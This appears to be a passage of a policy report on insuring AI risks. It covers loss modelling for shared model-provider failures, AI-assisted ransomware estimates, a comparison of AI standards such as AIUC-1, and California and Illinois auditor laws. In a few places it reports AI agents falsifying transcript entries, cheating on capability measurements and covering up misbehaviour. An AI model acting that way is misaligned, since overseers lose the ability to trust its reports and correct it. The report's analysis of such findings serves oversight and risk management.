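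An insurer that looked only at 1-in-50-year losses would think the shared provider had made its business safer. It would probably draw the same wrong conclusion from its own claims, because in most decades the provider wouldn't fail and the insurer would pay about $70 million a year. It might cut its prices in response, as a competitor with the same record would.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the probable maximum loss. If the chance of provider failure is 0.3% instead of 1%, the 1-in-250-year loss falls by about 97%. The same $3 billion disaster can still happen, but it is now rarer than once in 250 years. Insurers can reduce this problem by also calculating the average loss in the years beyond that threshold, which is still about $2.3 billion in this case.

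Trout and colleagues also want AI scenarios to show insurers how a loss would spread, when reinsurance would start to pay and how much of an insurer's capital the event would use up. Without such models, insurers rely on exclusions and on policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

### Finding out who depends on whom

The $3.05 billion figure also depends on the insurer knowing that 3,000 of its customers share a provider. If it knew of only 1,000, its model would put the 1-in-250-year loss at about $1.06 billion, roughly a third of the true figure.

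Customers are easy to miss because many don't know what they depend on. A dentist might buy booking software that uses an AI agent from a second company, which runs on a model from a third and a cloud service from a fourth. The dentist might honestly tell an insurer that they use no AI provider. Insurers would have to trace these chains supplier by supplier, much as cyber insurers already do for software and cloud services.

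Besides agents' reliance on model providers, Trout and colleagues list several other things that nobody systematically tracks:

- how many agents rely on the same few cloud companies, tools and sources of data
- which agents deal with one another, and how much traffic passes between them
- which components would disable large parts of that network if they failed

They also suggest tracking the age and size of the models that agents use, and the share of agents that meet a robust standard. Later, it might be worth recording how readily different models flatter users or cooperate with other agents, but researchers don't yet know whether these tendencies predict losses.

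The existing information is scattered. A model provider knows who pays it but may not know who uses its customers' products. A cloud company knows what runs in its data centres, and an insurer knows who holds its policies. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers get usage data from model providers, and that the council of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, track exposure across all its members.

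Publishing a complete map of dependencies would reveal companies' suppliers to their competitors and show attackers which component to target. An intermediary could instead keep the map private and tell each insurer only how many of its policyholders share a dependency, which is enough for the second step of a catastrophe model.

### Scenarios with and without figures

In September 2026 the risk-analytics company CyberCube announced I2T2, a framework for AI losses. It covers four ways AI affects insurance risk: information, intelligence, tactics and technology. CyberCube also defined six families of AI events. The announcement gives no probability or loss for any of them, so it helps mainly with the first step of a catastrophe model.

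CyberCube points out that AI losses don't fit into a single type of policy. A flawed answer can do harm even when the AI is working as designed and nobody has attacked it. The resulting claims might fall under cyber, professional liability, general liability or directors' insurance. An insurer that sells all four to the same firms could therefore pay several times for one event, and a model of its cyber policies alone would understate the total. CyberCube sells risk models to insurers, so it benefits if they think they need new ones, but this argument doesn't depend on trusting its data.

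In 2015, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which hackers blacked out much of the north-eastern United States. They estimated that the attack would cost the US economy $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, of which insurers would pay about $21 billion to $71 billion. Trout and colleagues present later cyber work by the same two organisations as an example for the AI field to follow.

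Cyber insurers have also modelled outages at large cloud companies for years. They therefore have a better starting point for modelling AI accumulation risk from cloud hosts than from any other source, though they would need to add the losses that arise when AI agents stop working.

Published figures for the other sources are much rougher. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They cite the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but they don't estimate how likely it is, so an insurer couldn't use their figure to set a price.

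Governments could speed up this work by asking for it. The US Federal Insurance Office already gives insurers a hypothetical terrorist attack to model every year, and Trout and colleagues propose that it choose one in which the attackers use AI. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee has also called for AI scenarios.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

A scenario needs a probability, but a new kind of event may have no records from which to estimate one. Structured expert judgement instead collects estimates from specialists under fixed rules meant to reduce bias. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert estimates to assess the risks of nuclear plants.

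SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, has applied the method to cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They looked most closely at ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In their scenario, skilled gangs of about ten people break into small companies through flaws in public websites or other online services, steal data and then encrypt the original files.

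Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly damage in a world where AI gave the gangs no real help.

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Separate range for each step | 6.4% | Separate range for each step |
| Average ransom per successful attack, counting victims who refuse to pay | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
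| Victim's cost of recovery | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values, with the two costs rounded to $0.8 million, gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Each input rests on further assumptions. To get the figure of ten gangs, Murray and colleagues started with 700 groups that carry out ransomware attacks and assumed that about 200 were skilled gangs. They then assumed that 40% of the skilled gangs target small companies, that 40% of the gangs targeting small companies use both theft and encryption, and that 29% of the gangs using both break in through software flaws. The sources gave different figures for the share of gangs that use both theft and encryption. If the share were 70%, the figure behind their high estimate, the yearly damage would be about $180 million.

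The chance of success is just as sensitive, because an attack must succeed at every step. If an attack had nine steps and each was 74% likely to work, the whole attack would succeed about 7% of the time. Raising each step to 78% would lift that to about 11%. Modest help from AI at every step could therefore raise the estimated damage a lot, but so could a small error in the experts' estimate for each step.

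To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to imagine that criminals had a model able to solve a particular benchmark task and all easier ones. For each input, the experts gave their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. A computer drew thousands of combinations from the answers, using one expert's estimates at a time so that an optimist's numbers weren't mixed with a pessimist's.

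This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the real experts but much lower estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs. The real experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones.

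The simulated experts' results for ransomware also had a very wide range. With the best AI of late 2025, 90% of the simulated totals were between about $9 million and $1.75 billion a year, with a peak near $103 million. With AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks, the range was about $30 million to $2.9 billion. Models have improved so much since 2025 that the second range is probably the better guide to the present, but it doesn't account for any improvement in defences.

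The estimates implied that late-2025 AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The decreases in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, are doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did, and this alone lowered the average by leaving out rare, very costly outcomes.

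An insurer also couldn't use the top of these ranges as a probable maximum loss, which is an estimate of the damage in an unusually bad year. The ranges describe uncertainty about the *average* yearly damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance of losses above a given amount, and that their method may handle extreme events badly. The model adds up separate attacks, so it can't show what would happen if one flaw let criminals into thousands of companies in the same week.

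### False precision

A critic could reasonably object that the $102 million figure looks like a measurement but is a chain of guesses. People who quote it will tend to leave out the range, and a regulator might write the figure into a rule. Consulting more experts may not help much, because they read the same reports and could all be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues partly agree, since they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

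They published the numbers anyway so that other experts could see where they disagree. Someone who thinks $102 million is too low can say whether they expect more gangs, more attempts or costlier attacks, and look for evidence. A verbal rating is much harder to argue with. When Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", readers couldn't tell whether the risk had grown by a tenth or tenfold.

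An insurer that avoids putting a number on a risk still has to judge how large it is. If it charges $9 million a year to cover the $3 billion provider failure, it is acting as if the annual chance of that failure were at most 0.3%. If it refuses to sell the cover at any price its customers would pay, it is acting as if the chance were too high for those prices to cover the expected loss.

This reply is a convincing defence of explicit assumptions, but it doesn't make the result accurate. The estimates are most useful when a decision depends on a threshold. In the example of the 10,000 firms, provider failure dominates the 1-in-250-year loss if the yearly chance of such a failure is above 0.4%. If every expert's range lies between 0.5% and 5%, the insurer knows it must plan for a $3 billion loss, even though the experts disagree by a factor of ten. If their ranges run from 0.1% to 1%, the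 insurer can't tell from the estimates whether it must plan for that loss, and it would be safer limiting how many of the provider's customers it covers.

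## How findings become guidance and standards

An insurer can use a catastrophe model to decide how many customers of one AI provider to cover. To make losses rarer, someone has to turn what evaluators and claims handlers learn into requirements that companies can follow and outsiders can check.

### From a wrong refund to a written requirement

In July 2026 AIUC, the company that sells AI insurance and publishes the AIUC-1 standard, sent comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* includes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The route from such a failure to a rule has six steps:

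1. **Failure.** An evaluator or claims handler finds that an agent paid refunds it should have refused.
2. **Safeguard.** An engineer proposes to let the agent use only approved payment tools and to cap the size and number of its payments.
3. **Test.** A tester tries to trick the agent into exceeding the cap. The tester should also try with the cap switched off, because an agent that refuses anyway gives no evidence that the cap works.
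4. **Requirement.** The authors of a standard generalise from the case. Requirement D003 of AIUC-1 calls for safeguards that stop an agent's tools from taking unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions outside their scope.
5. **Evidence.** An auditor inspects the tool settings, the payment limits and the records of what the agent did. Requirement D004 adds a test by outside experts at least every three months.
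6. **Revision.** The authors change the text as they learn more. Early in 2026, for example, AIUC retired two requirements and merged their content into others.

Most findings never become guidance or standards. A *research finding* is a claim about how systems behave, such as METR's estimate that OpenAI's agents had falsified entries in around 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. A *recommendation* proposes what to do. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour and advised companies to treat the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security.

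An auditor couldn't check that advice as it stands. A *framework* might make reliable logs a goal and let each company decide how to achieve it. An *auditable standard* needs a condition that a company can fail. For example, it might forbid agents from altering their own logs, which an auditor could test by trying to change a log with an agent's credentials. The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 already requires logs of agents' actions and includes controls for the logs' integrity.

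Evaluators can also influence documents that other bodies write. In 2024, METR commented on a draft about generative AI by NIST, the US standards agency. It also commented on a government draft about the misuse of powerful models, and suggested adding more guidance on how testers can draw out everything a model can do.

### Four documents compared

Companies that deploy AI agents can choose among at least four documents. The International Organization for Standardization publishes ISO 42001, and NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that promotes good practice in cloud computing, runs an assurance programme called STAR for AI. AIUC-1 is the only one of the four whose issuer also sells insurance.

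| | ISO 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Private international standards body | US government agency | Not-for-profit | Venture-backed company |
| First release | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Scope | How an organisation manages any machine-learning system | Risks of any machine-learning system, with a profile for generative AI | Mainly the security of language-model systems and their supply chain | Security, safety and reliability of agents that businesses deploy |
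| Revision | Every few years, probably five | Every few years | No known schedule | Quarterly |
| Openness | ISO sells the text | Free text | Public registry of assessments | Public registry of requirements |
| Certification | By accredited certification bodies | None | Self-assessment at Level 1, independent assessment at Level 2 | By AIUC, after an audit by a firm that AIUC accredits |
| Required test scores | None | None | None | Yes |

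Much of this comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for AIUC. Their disclosure lists three AIUC employees, but the author list shows four. Outsiders support parts of the comparison. The audit firm Linford & Co, in *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, also describes the ISO standard as relatively high-level. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, agrees that ISO 42001 covers a company's management system more than its agents' behaviour, and that NIST offers no direct route to certification.

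STAR for AI is based on a matrix of 243 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Coalfire's *AI Governance*. When Level 2 began in November 2025, companies needed ISO 42001 certification to qualify, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. Companies can now also build on ISO 27001, an older information-security standard, or SOC 2, a common type of audit report on a supplier's controls, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. Level 1 requires only a completed questionnaire, so a customer who sees the STAR name on a supplier's website should check which level it refers to.

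### One false answer under each document

An airline's chatbot might invent a refund policy, a type of false statement that engineers call a hallucination. Trout and colleagues compare how the four documents deal with this hazard.

Under ISO 42001, the airline would have to define and document how it verifies that the chatbot works, but the standard doesn't mention hallucinations or set a minimum score. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix has a general control on checking outputs, which covers false answers but doesn't specify how to prevent them. NIST's profile for generative AI calls the problem "confabulation" and recommends ways to measure and reduce it. The airline wouldn't have to follow these recommendations, because NIST's framework is voluntary.

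AIUC-1 goes furthest. Requirement D001 calls for safeguards against hallucinations, and its controls include citations for users, labels for uncertain answers, and filters that check whether the airline's documents support an answer. D002 requires outside experts to test for false answers at least every three months. E003 requires a plan for hallucinations that cost customers a lot of money, with a named person responsible for carrying it out.

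However, the example favors AIUC-1 because it concerns false answers, while STAR for AI concentrates on cybersecurity. The result could be different if the hazard were a flaw at a model provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix assigns responsibilities to cloud companies and model providers as well as to the firms that use them. AIUC-1 leaves out controls for those upstream companies and requires only that its customers vet them, though a bad update from a model provider is one of the main ways thousands of firms could suffer losses at once.

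Trout and colleagues report that an agent must reach certain benchmarks to get AIUC-1 certification, but D002 doesn't specify how many false answers an agent may give. The list of evidence for D002, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, covers the testers' qualifications, the methods, the findings and the follow-up, but doesn't specify a limit either. A customer would have to find the pass mark elsewhere to know how strict the test is.

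A chatbot with a perfect test score may still give many false answers in use. One that gives false answers 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 300 test questions without a mistake. After such a result, the airline can be reasonably confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, which would allow up to 10,000 false answers in a million conversations. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 correct answers in a row, on questions that resemble what customers really ask.

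AIUC-1 requires much less for the worst harms. F002 calls on companies to "implement or document guardrails" against the use of their systems in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, but there is no matching requirement for quarterly outside tests of those guardrails. This may be reasonable for an airline, whose chatbot is unlikely to help anyone with a weapon, but an AIUC-1 certificate is poor evidence about catastrophic risk.

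### Guidance without a pass mark

METR writes guidance for frontier developers, but no auditor certifies that they follow it. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies in which companies explain how they will handle severe risks. METR published the first edition in August 2024 and the latest in December 2025. The nine elements include testing during training and before and after deployment, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

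METR helped develop the kind of company AI safety policy that it now catalogues. In September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it described the basic components of these policies and why it thought they were promising. Its later comparison of the policies can help a company write its first one and help critics find differences between them. Nvidia and Cohere, for example, focus on risks in particular fields of use as well as on catastrophes, while xAI and the coding company Magic rely more than most on benchmark scores.

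But a list of what companies have in common can't show what they should do. If most of them dropped a safeguard, an accurate new edition of the list would have to drop it too. METR warns readers of its separate index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, not to take a policy's inclusion as an endorsement. The index also lists companies, such as Mistral, that had signed a shared safety commitment without publishing a policy.

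METR's advice on disclosure is closer to a recommendation. In June 2025 it published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which sets out what information would help outsiders understand those risks. In July 2026 it outlined how independent researchers should investigate agents that defy people's intentions, including the questions to answer, the access they might need and how to share the findings. It published this outline one day before agreeing to the terms of its inquiry at OpenAI, which left out several questions a regulator would ask. Readers can compare an actual inquiry with guidance of this kind, even though OpenAI had no duty to follow it.

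A company that follows both METR and AIUC-1 could get conflicting advice. Requirement B003 of AIUC-1 limits what a company reveals to attackers, such as details of model architecture, training data and performance metrics. Outsiders need some of the same details to judge a frontier model. The conflict is mild for an airline, which has little information about the model it rents. A frontier developer could resolve it by giving full details to an assessor and a shorter account to the public, but it shouldn't be able to use B003 to justify publishing nothing.

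Recommendations are also more useful when readers can find out which ones a company acted on. For example, after reviewing OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, METR published details of outside recommendations and of OpenAI's follow-up.

### Findings that are surprising or dangerous

METR's *Notes on Scientific Communication* (August 2025) is about the trade-offs in publishing results that are surprising or hard to summarise. A surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a mistake, which is a good reason to check it for longer. But if the result is right, companies keep using the unsafe system during the delay.

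METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon as either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A limit such as "a horizon below 40 hours" would not work in a standard, because the same test results could put the model above or below it. The cheating itself was a firmer finding, and a standard could more easily require developers to search for it and report how often it occurs.

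Dangerous findings, such as a way to defeat a safeguard, need different handling. Security researchers commonly tell the affected company first and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. AIUC-1 addresses part of this by having companies restrict access to adversarial test records. A standard can still name the type of attack and require protection against it while the prompts stay confidential, but customers then have to trust the tester's claim that the prompts were difficult.

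### Controls for the whole network

A certified agent can still be part of an unsafe network, because each certificate covers one company or system. Trout and colleagues compare today's agents to the early internet, before shared protocols made communication secure and efficient, and propose four kinds of common infrastructure.

| Control | Purpose | What one company can adopt now | What remains a proposal |
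|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | Moves work to another provider when one fails | Its own backup arrangements | A shared protocol that developers build in by default |
| Barriers between organisations' agents | Stop malicious instructions from spreading | Filters on what its own agents receive, as in AIUC-1 | Firewalls for traffic between organisations |
| Circuit breakers | Slow or isolate groups of agents that behave abnormally | Payment limits and ways to stop its own agents | A halt that covers agents at many companies |
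| Agent identity | Lets a company verify whose agent it is dealing with and what that agent may do | Optional controls in AIUC-1 | A global system of identities and permissions |

Existing traffic limits and automatic switches to smaller models mostly help individual organisations cope with heavy demand. They weren't built to contain harmful behaviour that spreads among agents. None of the four controls is yet ready for companies to adopt at the level of the whole network.

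Rerouting work from a failed provider could overload the others. In the Menlo Ventures survey, Anthropic handled 40% of enterprise usage, and OpenAI and Google together handled 48%. If Anthropic failed and all of its work moved to those two, their combined load from these customers would rise by about 83%. Without enough spare capacity, they could fail too. A shared protocol would therefore need to specify which work can wait, and a hospital's agents should probably get priority over a shop's.

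Circuit breakers illustrate why the network needs controls that a single firm can't supply. Suppose the agents at each of 1,000 companies normally average ten bad payments a week, and a shared fault raises that average to twelve. A single company wouldn't notice, since chance alone would produce twelve or more in about 30% of ordinary weeks. Across all the companies, the total would rise from 10,000 to 12,000. If ordinary mistakes are independent, that increase is twenty standard deviations, and a monitor with the combined figures would detect it at once.

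Someone would have to run that monitor and have the authority to act on it. A stock exchange can halt trading because the trades pass through it, but no single system handles the actions of agents at different companies. Model providers and cloud hosts come closest, but they might hesitate to call a halt because they would lose revenue. A false alarm would also interrupt thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong. Trout and colleagues don't propose a threshold or an operator for the breaker, so it is still far from an auditable requirement.

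Agent identity is the most developed of the four. AIUC-1 describes how a company can give each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and a card listing its abilities and permissions. Google's A2A protocol lets agents communicate with each other, but Trout and colleagues think it was designed for use within an organisation, not for checking strangers' agents on the open web.

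AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, is also less demanding than its advice to the Financial Stability Board. AIUC proposed to the Board that every agent in scope should have a unique identity and that staff should be able to pause it. In AIUC-1, identity controls and real-time intervention are both optional, so a customer who cares about either would need to check whether the certified company included it.

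### Detailed rules or general principles

AI changes within months, which gives people a reason to distrust detailed rules. A standard that requires a particular filter may force companies to keep it after somebody invents a better one. A general duty to verify that a system works stays valid when the technology changes. ISO 42001, for example, applies to both a recommendation algorithm from the 2010s and a current agent, so companies don't have to keep relearning it.

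Trout and colleagues reply that phrases such as "state of the art" and "best practices" give little guidance to users or auditors. Under a general duty, an airline could document a check of ten easy questions, and the auditor would have few grounds to object. Insurers would learn little from the resulting certificate, since it could mean very different things at two companies.

The text of AIUC-1 suggests that the two sides are closer than they seem. D001 says only to "implement safeguards or technical controls to prevent hallucinated outputs", which is nearly as general as anything in ISO 42001. The detail is in the controls and tests beneath it, so AIUC could replace the filters and test questions every quarter and leave that sentence unchanged for years.

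Rules that require results also stay useful longer than rules that require methods. Trout and colleagues compare checking whether a car has brakes with checking whether it stops within a set distance. A carmaker that invents better brakes can pass the distance test without waiting for a new rule. For an AI agent, the equivalent measure is the share of attacks that succeed or of answers that are false. Tests also need frequent revision, because companies will train their agents to pass them, but revising them is easier than keeping a list of approved safeguards up to date.

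Quarterly revision has drawbacks, which Trout and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call AIUC-1 burdensome and something of a moving target. A company audited once a year would face several new editions between audits, and its customers would need to know which edition it had passed. Outsiders also have less time to object to a change. ISO is slow partly because many national bodies have to agree, while AIUC can revise its standard much faster on its own authority. Fast revision is probably right for tests of agents, but it makes it more important that whoever writes the tests is independent.

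### One company as author, certifier and insurer

AIUC writes AIUC-1, accredits the auditors, runs the recurring technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Outside firms collect evidence on a company's policies and safeguards, while AIUC tests how the agent behaves and decides whether to certify it. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI, a British standards and certification company, audits operational controls.

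Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated. He cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who argues that conflicts of interest arise at every step. The customer chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser adds that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor could certify a harmless product and advertise the certificate beside a riskier one. AIUC could easily fix this, because it offered the Financial Stability Board a definition in July 2026.

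Some of these combinations are older than AI. Underwriters Laboratories wrote standards and tested products against them, and the Cloud Security Alliance offers automated validation of questionnaires based on its own matrix. A body that tests against its own rules learns where they are vague, which helps it improve them. But neither organisation depends on selling insurance to the companies it approves.

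AIUC's founders see the insurance as a strength. "Insurance & standards go hand-in-hand", its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025). According to Zeltser, they argue that AIUC loses money when a certified agent fails, so it has a reason to be strict that the rating agencies lacked. This would be a good reply if AIUC paid the claims itself, but it does not.

But a company that sells insurance doesn't always bear the losses. Some sell policies for another insurer and earn a commission. Suppose AIUC worked this way, earning a 15% commission on a $100,000 premium, and a lenient certificate added $40,000 to the expected claims. The other insurer would bear the $40,000, and AIUC would still receive its $15,000. AIUC would still have some reason to be careful, because the insurer could later lower the commission or end the agreement, but that reason would be weaker than if AIUC bore the losses.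 The founders' argument therefore depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears.

The incentive would also apply only to insured losses. If AIUC's policies excluded losses from a model provider's failure, as Trout and colleagues advise insurers to do for now, the insurance would give AIUC no direct reason to test how well an agent handles such a failure.

Combining the roles is defensible while the market is small, because few other firms know how to test agents, but AIUC should not remain the only tester for its own certificate. It could let customers choose among several accredited testers, and it could publish its pass marks and the number of applicants who fail. The number of failures would be especially informative, because if every applicant eventually passed, readers couldn't tell whether AIUC had improved weak agents or set its pass marks too low.

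If AIUC-1 became so widely used that thousands of companies relied on the same tester and the same questions, an error in the test would affect all of them, and insurers would be overconfident about all of them at once. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that dependence on a few assurance providers could become a source of "correlated false confidence". John Bautista, a lawyer who helped create AIUC-1, told Fortune that companies need "one clear standard". A second standard with different tests would cost companies more, but it could catch failures that the first one missed.

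### Evidence that the standards reduce harm

There appears to be no published evidence that any of the four documents has reduced harm from AI. Trout and colleagues say that a standard must reduce harm to be credible, but their evidence comes from electrical safety. The two certification schemes for language models began only in 2025, so a lack of results doesn't show that they have failed.

Proving that certification reduces losses would require data from many companies. Suppose 1% of uncertified firms suffer a serious loss from an AI agent each year and certification halves that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 certified firms and as many uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification, so the fairest comparison would be between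 similar firms that a large customer had required to certify at different times.

Researchers could measure false answers much sooner than serious losses, because false answers are far more common. They could test agents before and after certification and compare them with similar agents whose owners hadn't applied. AIUC already tests certified agents every quarter, but scores on its own tests could rise just because companies had learned which questions to expect. An outside evaluator with new questions could check whether the agents had become more truthful.

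## What laws ask of independent assessors

AIUC alone decides which firms may audit companies against its standard. Governments have also started to decide who may assess AI. A law about assessors can do any of three things: license them, require companies to hire them, or protect companies that pass from some lawsuits. In 2026 California passed a law to license AI assessors, but it doesn't require anyone to hire them. An early version would also have protected the developers of certified products in court. Illinois required audits the same year but didn't license the auditors.

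### Licensed verifiers in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It lets California's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. It sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

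An applicant has to show that it can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable methods for doing so. It proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and reaches its conclusions without being controlled by the company it assesses. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. Apollo Research already follows almost the same rule on fees.

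The law also requires the agency to consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, use the company's hardware and offices, so the agency will have to decide whether relying on a company for access counts as operational dependence. If it does, the evaluators who know the most about a company could fail to qualify.

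Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and lists changes in its governance, funding and application details. It doesn't have to include any assessment results, so the public could learn how an IVO works without learning which companies it found unsafe.

No company has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature.

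### What happened to the protection from lawsuits

The first version of SB 813 gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a plan in which the state's Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone, its developer could use the certificate as a defence against any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

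The committee thought this came close to total immunity. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, whose family can't hold either the company or the software's developer liable. The certifier might lose its designation, but that wouldn't compensate the family.

The bill changed several times over the next 17 months, as the committee analyses and the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

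| Version | Who would designate the private bodies | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | A certificate defeats claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The Attorney General | The court presumes that the developer of a certified product took due care, until it hears evidence to the contrary |
| January 2026 | A new state AI commission | None |
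| July 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026 (final) | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The presumption of May 2025 was weaker than it sounds, because an injured person usually has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. The final law is weaker still. If a company had an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813, the court can consider that along with the other evidence. The audit could even hurt the company, for example if the company ignored a fault the auditor had warned it about.

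The final version dropped the original bill's guaranteed protection. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the original bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that courts could already consider whether a defendant had followed good safety standards. If that is correct, the final clause mostly confirms what judges could do before.

Removing the shield was probably wise. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, believed that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. The Attorney General would have had to designate at least one. A few private bodies could therefore have decided whether injured people could successfully sue the companies that were paying those bodies for certificates. But without the shield, SB 813 gives developers no strong legal reason to hire an IVO.

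### The auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with California law.

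Registration is a much lower bar than designation as an IVO. The auditor pays a fee, lists its certifications and describes its services and standards, but the agency doesn't have to test its competence. The law relies mainly on rules about how auditors behave afterwards:

- An auditor may not audit a system or control that it largely designed, built or ran for the client.
- It may not assign someone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months.
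- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client until they finish.
- The report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access.

The rule about limitations is especially useful because it would make an auditor disclose what a company did not provide. But the auditor gives this report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it.

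An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from working for a client within 12 months after an audit. The final law has a weaker rule, under which an auditor could finish a lenient report and apply for a job at the company days later. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. The agency can set fees up to its reasonable costs. If 20 auditors registered and split the lower estimate equally, each would pay $250,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford much more easily than a small nonprofit.

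Neither law requires audits. California had repeatedly considered audit requirements and dropped them. An early version of its 2025 frontier AI law would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. By July 2026 no AI audit requirement had become law in the state, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee says this is because nobody had settled who could conduct audits, what standards auditors should apply and how to hold them accountable. California therefore decided to deal with the auditors first. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects the two laws to be a first step toward a system with more required audits.

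Virginia has only ordered a study. According to PolicyRisk, a state law directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what effect it would have. The governor approved the law on 8 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The study concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, the same harms that California's original bill covered.

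### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 resembles frontier AI laws in California and New York, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires an independent audit. The requirement applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must be audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

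The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the process works:

1. The developer hires an outside firm that has experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer may require it to read on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.
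3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. It describes important deviations, assesses internal controls, explains its methods and discloses the conflicts of interest of everyone involved.
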